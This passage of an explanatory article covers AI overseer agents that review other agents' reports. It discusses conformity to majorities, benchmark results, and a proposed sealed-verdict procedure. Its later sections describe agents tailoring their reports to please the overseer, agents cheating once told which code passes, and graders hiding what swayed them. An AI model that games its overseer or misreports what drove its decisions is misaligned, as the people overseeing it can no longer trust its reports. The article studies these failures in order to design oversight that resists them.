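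The test of weighing used 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One agent, the area chair, read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended accepting or rejecting the paper. A second agent, the program chair, read the recommendation and the same material, then made the final decision. Three of the reviews were generic and argued against the conference's real decision, while the fourth was specific and argued for it.

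The verification test used 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the correct fact in the record. They counted how often the model's ruling repeated the error.

To test relaying, the researchers had a model write reports on 120 UK parliamentary inquiries from the witnesses' written evidence. In each inquiry, two witnesses made a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. The researchers counted how many of the claims cited in the reports appeared without either limitation.

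The table shows the results when the prompt gave only the role and the task.

| Model | Followed the generic majority | Decided the same way from the paper alone | Repeated the false fact | Dropped both limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 2% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 1% | 44% |
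| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 0% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 4% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 5% | 57% |
| All eight | 48% | 31% | 3% | 47% |

The models read the material, opening every file in the median episode. General ability did not predict the results well: GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on an independent capability index but had the worst average score on the three duties.

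Only 2.9% of all the rulings, with and without extra instructions, repeated the false fact. That is encouraging, but the models may have relied on their memory of these famous cases instead of checking the record, and an overseer would have no such memory of a new code change.

The figures for dropped limitations are better for comparing models than as absolute rates, because three people labelled a sample of the same reports and their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%. Dropping a limitation would still matter in the code review. If the callers agent writes "no other program uses the old format, but I could not open the phone apps", an overseer that drops the second half would treat an open question as a reason to merge.

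### How much the majority added

An official who sides with the majority may have reached the same view independently. To separate agreement from influence, Xie and colleagues also had each model decide from the paper alone. Without reviews, the models went against the real decision 31% of the time, compared with 48% when a generic majority argued against it. The reviews therefore raised the rate by about 17 percentage points. They made no difference to Claude Opus 5's overall rate, but raised GLM-5.3's by 47 points.

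The reviews' arguments influenced the models more than the scores did. Removing every score reduced how often the models followed the majority by only 3 points. The size of the majority mattered much more. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the models followed a two-to-one majority in 28% of decisions, a three-to-one majority in 53% and a four-to-one majority in 62%.

When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models favoured the specific side more than when they saw only the paper, whichever side it argued for. So they respond to detailed arguments, but enough generic reviews can outweigh a detailed one. In the code review, the callers agent could be the only one to report a specific problem, that the new code rejects the old app's tokens, while four others report that the tests pass and the code looks clean.

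Following the majority isn't always a mistake, though. The conference's decision is only a reference point, and conferences sometimes accept weak papers. In a pilot with four papers, two people checked the reviewers' claims and found the lone reviewer's claims accurate more often than the majority's. Yet one judged the majority's side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. The benchmark shows that the number of reviews sways the models, but not how often this makes their decisions worse.

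### Telling the overseer its duties

Xie and colleagues then added a short list of duties to the prompt. The area chair was to judge the evidence instead of counting votes, and the program chair was to override any recommendation that merely tallied them. The rate of following the majority fell from 48% to 28%, and lost limitations fell from 47% to 33%. The share of rulings that named and rejected the lawyer's false fact rose from 9% to 25%.

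The instructions made the models less likely to agree with the majority when it was right. In another version of the test, three specific reviews supported the real decision and one generic review opposed it. The models agreed with that majority 99% of the time without the list of duties and 91% of the time with it.

Whether the list helps therefore depends on how often the majority is wrong. Suppose the majority is right in a share *f* of cases, and the reviews look like those in the experiment. The final decision then matches the real one at these rates:

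without the duties: 0.99*f* + 0.52(1 − *f*)

with the duties: 0.91*f* + 0.72(1 − *f*)

The list of duties helps only if the majority is wrong in more than about 29% of cases. In a separate set of papers with real three-to-one splits, the majority differed from the conference's decision 22% of the time. At that rate, the formulas predict 89% accuracy without the duties and 87% with them. Deciding from the paper alone gives 69% accuracy, so in this example an overseer would do much worse by ignoring its agents than by following them too readily.

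The same instructions can also work differently in different software. On 20 difficult cases per setting, the list of duties raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score by 26 points in DeepSeek's own agent program but by only 2 points in the program that ran the main experiment. A developer would have to test such instructions in the system that will use them.

### A second judge rarely overruled the first

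The program chair was supposed to catch the area chair's mistakes. When the generic majority argued against the real decision, the program chair's verdict matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. With the list of duties, it matched in 891 of 939 cases, and one model, Qwen, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

Both chairs read the same paper and reviews, so they would often have agreed anyway. But the second chair gave little protection against the first one's errors. An overseer added to approve another overseer's decision would probably give just as little protection if it read that decision before forming its own view.

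*POIROT* (2026) instead has the agents diagnose their own team's failures. After a failed task, each agent reviews its own part of the work and commits to an assessment of what went wrong, and then the agents vote privately on the cause. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, this was more accurate than having one model judge the whole record. When the agents shared their assessments before voting, they more often made the same mistakes as one another, and accuracy fell. Letting them question one another made them less unanimous but did not restore the lost accuracy. Collecting independent opinions cost 5 to 23 times as much as using the single judge.

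### Leaders who end where they started

An overseer can also be too hard to influence. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* describes a simulated group that discussed a trade proposal China had drafted. GPT-4o played every member, including a leader with the final say. The leader called the proposal a pragmatic way to reduce tensions, while several advisers objected to China's record on intellectual property and currency. Over 11 rounds, the group added staged milestones, US-led oversight and automatic penalties. The leader ended up supporting the proposal more strongly than any adviser did.

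The earlier finding that leaders in these groups rarely revised their positions comes from reading selected transcripts, so there is no measured rate. The prompts also told agents to stay in character, which discourages them from changing their minds. And the leader in this example had some reason to stay in favour, because the new safeguards answered part of the advisers' objections. In the human experiments that the study simulated, consulting advisers did not significantly reduce leaders' biases either.

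Unlike the chairs in RI-Bench, these leaders were not easily influenced, possibly because they could see their own earlier statements. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of seeing an earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and answered again. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half that answer was replaced with "xx".

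Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of the changes made with the answer hidden were probably random, since a model may answer the same question differently the second time. But when the answer was visible, Gemma changed it only when the advice contradicted it.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models' changes in confidence with what probability theory would justify. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them relative to advice that agreed. An overseer could therefore hold too firmly to its earlier view in some cases and overreact to an objection in others, depending on what it can see and what the agents' reports contain.

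### Choosing one answer or blending several

An overseer that has read the agents' reports can choose the best one or combine them into a new answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared these approaches on 42 open-ended tasks, including debugging, ethics questions and summaries. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. In one version, a panel of three other models chose the best answer; in another, the three models that had written the answers voted; and in the third, Claude Sonnet blended the answers into one. The panel then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means that using three models brought no benefit.

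| Method | Win rate with the original panel | Win rate with two independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel chooses the best answer | 81% | 61% |
| The three authors vote | 50% | 51% |
| One model blends the answers | 18% | 31% |

The original panel scored answers it had selected, which probably inflated the 81%. The independent judges still ranked the three methods in the same order. The comparison may also be unfair to blending, because one model blended the answers in a single pass while three models took part in the selection.

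Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let *M* be the average quality of the answers, *O* the average quality of the best answer to each question, and *s* the skill of whoever chooses. Random choice has a skill of 0 and perfect choice has a skill of 1:

expected quality = sO + (1 − s)M

A mixed team beats the best single model, with quality μ, if the chooser's skill is above a threshold:

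s* = (μ − M) ÷ (O − M)

For example, if the average answer scores 60, the best answer to each question averages 80 and the best single agent scores 70, the threshold is 0.5. In a pilot, the researchers estimated it at about 0.57. An overseer whose skill is below the threshold would do better to use one strong agent than to choose among several. In this model, blending the answers counts as having almost no skill, because the good parts of the best answer are lost among the rest.

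In the code review, a blended answer might be "mostly safe, with some compatibility concerns", which leaves it unclear whether to merge the change. But choosing the best report also fails in a hidden profile, because no single report contains the whole problem. The overseer should combine compatible facts from the reports and then choose between "safe" and "not safe".

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a similar procedure to find errors in a model's reasoning. Several models first judge the reasoning independently. Another judge then does the same task, but it also sees their verdicts and is told to verify them, merge them and fill any gaps. This judge therefore has to examine the original material as well as the verdicts.

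### Sealing the overseer's view

A sealed view can reveal both kinds of failure, because it shows where the overseer stood before it read the reports. In the code review, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The overseer reads the code and records its verdict, its confidence, its reasons and the kind of finding that would change its mind.
2. The program locks the record and hides it from the agents.
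3. When all five agents have finished, the overseer reads their reports in random order, without a count of their verdicts.
4. It gives a final verdict and explains what changed and which finding changed it. If it keeps its verdict, it explains why the best contrary finding was not enough.
5. The program checks that any finding the overseer cites appears in a report, and runs a test of the finding if one exists.

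If the overseer's sealed verdict was "safe" and the callers agent has reported the old phone app, the explanation matters as much as the final verdict.

| Final verdict | Overseer's explanation | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not safe | "The new code rejects the old app's tokens, and 30,000 customers use the app." | It cites evidence that someone can check |
| Not safe | "Four of the five reviewers disagree with me." | It followed the count, which makes sense only if the reviewers' mistakes are largely independent |
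| Safe | "The 30,000 logins came from an automatic test, not from customers." | It answered the objection with a claim that someone can check |
| Safe | "The change still looks sound." | It kept its view without answering the objection |

Over many changes, a developer can also compare the accuracy of the sealed and final verdicts. If the final verdicts are no more accurate, either the agents add nothing or the overseer uses their reports badly.

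No published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure. In RI-Bench, the decisions made from the paper alone resemble sealed views, but they came from separate runs, so the chairs who read the reviews had never committed to a position. Kumaran and colleagues came closer by having Gemma answer before it received advice. But the advice was just an answer with an accuracy figure, and Gemma did not have to explain why it changed its answer.

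Their results raise the practical question of whether the overseer should see its own record while it reads the reports. If it does, it may stick to its first verdict. A developer could avoid this by having one copy of the overseer write the sealed view and a second copy read the reports and decide. After the second copy decides, the program would show it the record and ask it to explain any difference. The second copy might follow the majority more easily, but comparing its decision with the record would reveal this.

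Some models may keep any position they have taken. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated juries, and in one condition GPT-4o jurors formed their own first opinions. They changed their votes only 0.7 times per trial on average, about as rarely as when the researchers had assigned their positions, and none of the three trials reached a verdict. Llama 4 Scout jurors changed their votes 3.3 times per trial, and one of their three juries became unanimous. Three trials per condition are too few for a reliable estimate, but a developer could check for this difference before choosing an overseer.

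Asking an overseer for reasons may help it resist the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that telling models to reason step by step reduced conformity to a unanimous majority from 13.3% to 6.7% across twelve models. The models could already see the majority's answer as they reasoned, so the result supports asking for reasons with the final verdict. It doesn't show whether writing reasons before seeing the majority's answer has the same effect.

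The overseer's explanation may also leave out what changed its mind. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values silently shape their answers, examined AI graders that could see which model had written each answer. In 1,500 grading runs, the graders never mentioned those labels in their visible comments. An overseer could similarly adopt the majority's verdict and then cite the phone app as its reason. The fifth step would confirm that the finding is real, but not that it caused the overseer to change its view.

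To find the cause, a developer can rerun the last stage with altered reports. Removing the app finding should restore the verdict of "safe" if that finding mattered. If the overseer based its verdict on the evidence, changing the other agents' verdicts while keeping their findings should make little difference.

A formula, rather than the overseer, could combine the agents' verdicts. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central agent receives reports with a true-or-false verdict, a confidence and a short justification. A formula then combines the central agent's judgement with the others', using a weight the researchers set. A developer could calculate the ideal weights described earlier from past accuracy, and require an explanation whenever the overseer's verdict differs from the formula's. The formula would fail on a hidden profile, because the verdicts it combines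 are misleading.

### When the agents can guess the overseer's view

Agents can still guess what a sealed record contains. They can learn as much from the overseer's past decisions as from an unusual request in its instructions. If they can read its last 100 decisions, and it approved the change in 95 of them, they can expect it to favour "safe" again.

Rewards give the agents a reason to act on such a guess. Suppose the callers agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the change is unsafe and a 90% chance that the overseer will call it safe. If the agent earns a point for being right about what happens after the merge, it should answer "not safe". If it earns a point for matching the overseer, it should answer "safe". The two rewards lead to opposite reports from the same evidence, even though the overseer has said nothing.

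People also misreport when they don't know what the decision-maker thinks. *Delegation to a Group* (Fehrler and Janas, 2021) models experts who care only about looking competent. The decision-maker, or principal, must choose between A and B but cannot gather evidence herself. Competent experts who pay for information always learn the right answer, while incompetent ones often learn nothing. The principal can ask each expert separately and then decide, or let the experts discuss the question in secret and decide as a group.

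An expert who tells the principal "I don't know" looks incompetent, so in the model, uninformed experts guess and present the guess as knowledge. Among themselves, experts can admit ignorance and follow someone who knows. But they have less reason to gather information in a group, because the benefit is shared and the principal sees only the joint decision.

Bluffing can make a group less accurate. In the experiment, half of the experts were competent, and incompetent experts had a 10% chance of learning the answer. If information is free and everyone gets it, an expert knows the answer 55% of the time, and at least one of two experts knows it 79.75% of the time. When neither knows it, they guess and are right half the time, so two experts who share honestly are right 89.9% of the time overall.

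If uninformed experts bluff instead, each message to the principal is right 77.5% of the time. When the two messages conflict, the principal can't tell which one is a guess, so the second message doesn't raise her accuracy above 77.5%.

Fehrler and Janas tested these predictions with 324 participants, in groups of one principal and two experts. Experts who knew the answer nearly always reported it. Experts who didn't know admitted it in 78% of their messages to each other but in only 36% of those to the principal. Admissions to the principal fell from 44% in the first five rounds to 30% in the next five. When information was most expensive, competent experts bought it 70% of the time if the principal consulted them separately and 60% if the principal consulted them as a group. Groups were more accurate than separately consulted experts when information was free or most expensive, but the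 difference was not significant at the middle price.

One version of the experiment is especially close to an overseer with a panel of agents. The experts discussed the question in private and sent a joint recommendation to a principal, who made the decision. Uninformed experts were about as honest with one another as when the group itself decided. The principals followed the recommendation 98.5% of the time, but when they could choose, 54% preferred to consult the experts separately.

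This supports letting agents confer before they report, but the experiment left out the main danger, which is that discussion can spread mistakes. Its informed experts were always right, so one could not mislead another with false evidence, whereas reviewing agents can be confidently wrong. A developer can get some of the same honesty by requiring every report to include a section on what the agent did not check, and by never marking an agent down for filling it in. Otherwise, an agent checking callers that ran out of time might write "no other program is affected" instead of admitting that it had not looked.

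### Do language models write for the judge?

Developers can give language-model agents an incentive similar to human career concerns by training them on the overseer's ratings or keeping only the agents it rates highly. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that hides an overseer's view, varies the clues agents get about it and measures whether they adjust their reports.

The available evidence is less direct. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated more often after reading a sentence about which code the system would accept. Xie and colleagues cite experiments by Aengus Lynch and others in which how a label would be used biased the label a model gave. Both suggest that what will happen to an answer can influence it, but neither involves guessing a judge's opinion.

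Reading the agents' reports for signs of this would probably miss many cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six models on a test of honesty. For every model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign that the model thought it was being evaluated. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether the models rarely noticed the evaluation or noticed it but rarely wrote that down.

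A developer could learn more from a controlled comparison that gives the same code change to two sets of agents. One set would see a history in which the overseer approved nearly everything, and the other would see one in which it rejected nearly everything. If the two sets' reports differed consistently, and by more than reports vary across repeated runs with the same history, that would show that the agents respond to the overseer's record. A second comparison could reward one set for agreeing with the overseer and the other for reports that prove accurate after the merge.

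Some of the clues are easy to remove. The program can start new agents for each change, withhold past verdicts from them and score them on what later happens to the code. The developer can also fix the agents' instructions before the overseer reads the change, or have another model write them. In its discussion mode, *Reasoning Jury* uses a moderator that sees only what the jurors say, not the reasoning they are judging. The moderator chooses who speaks next and asks jurors to clarify or defend a point. Such a moderator starts with no view for the agents to detect, although it could form one from the discussion.
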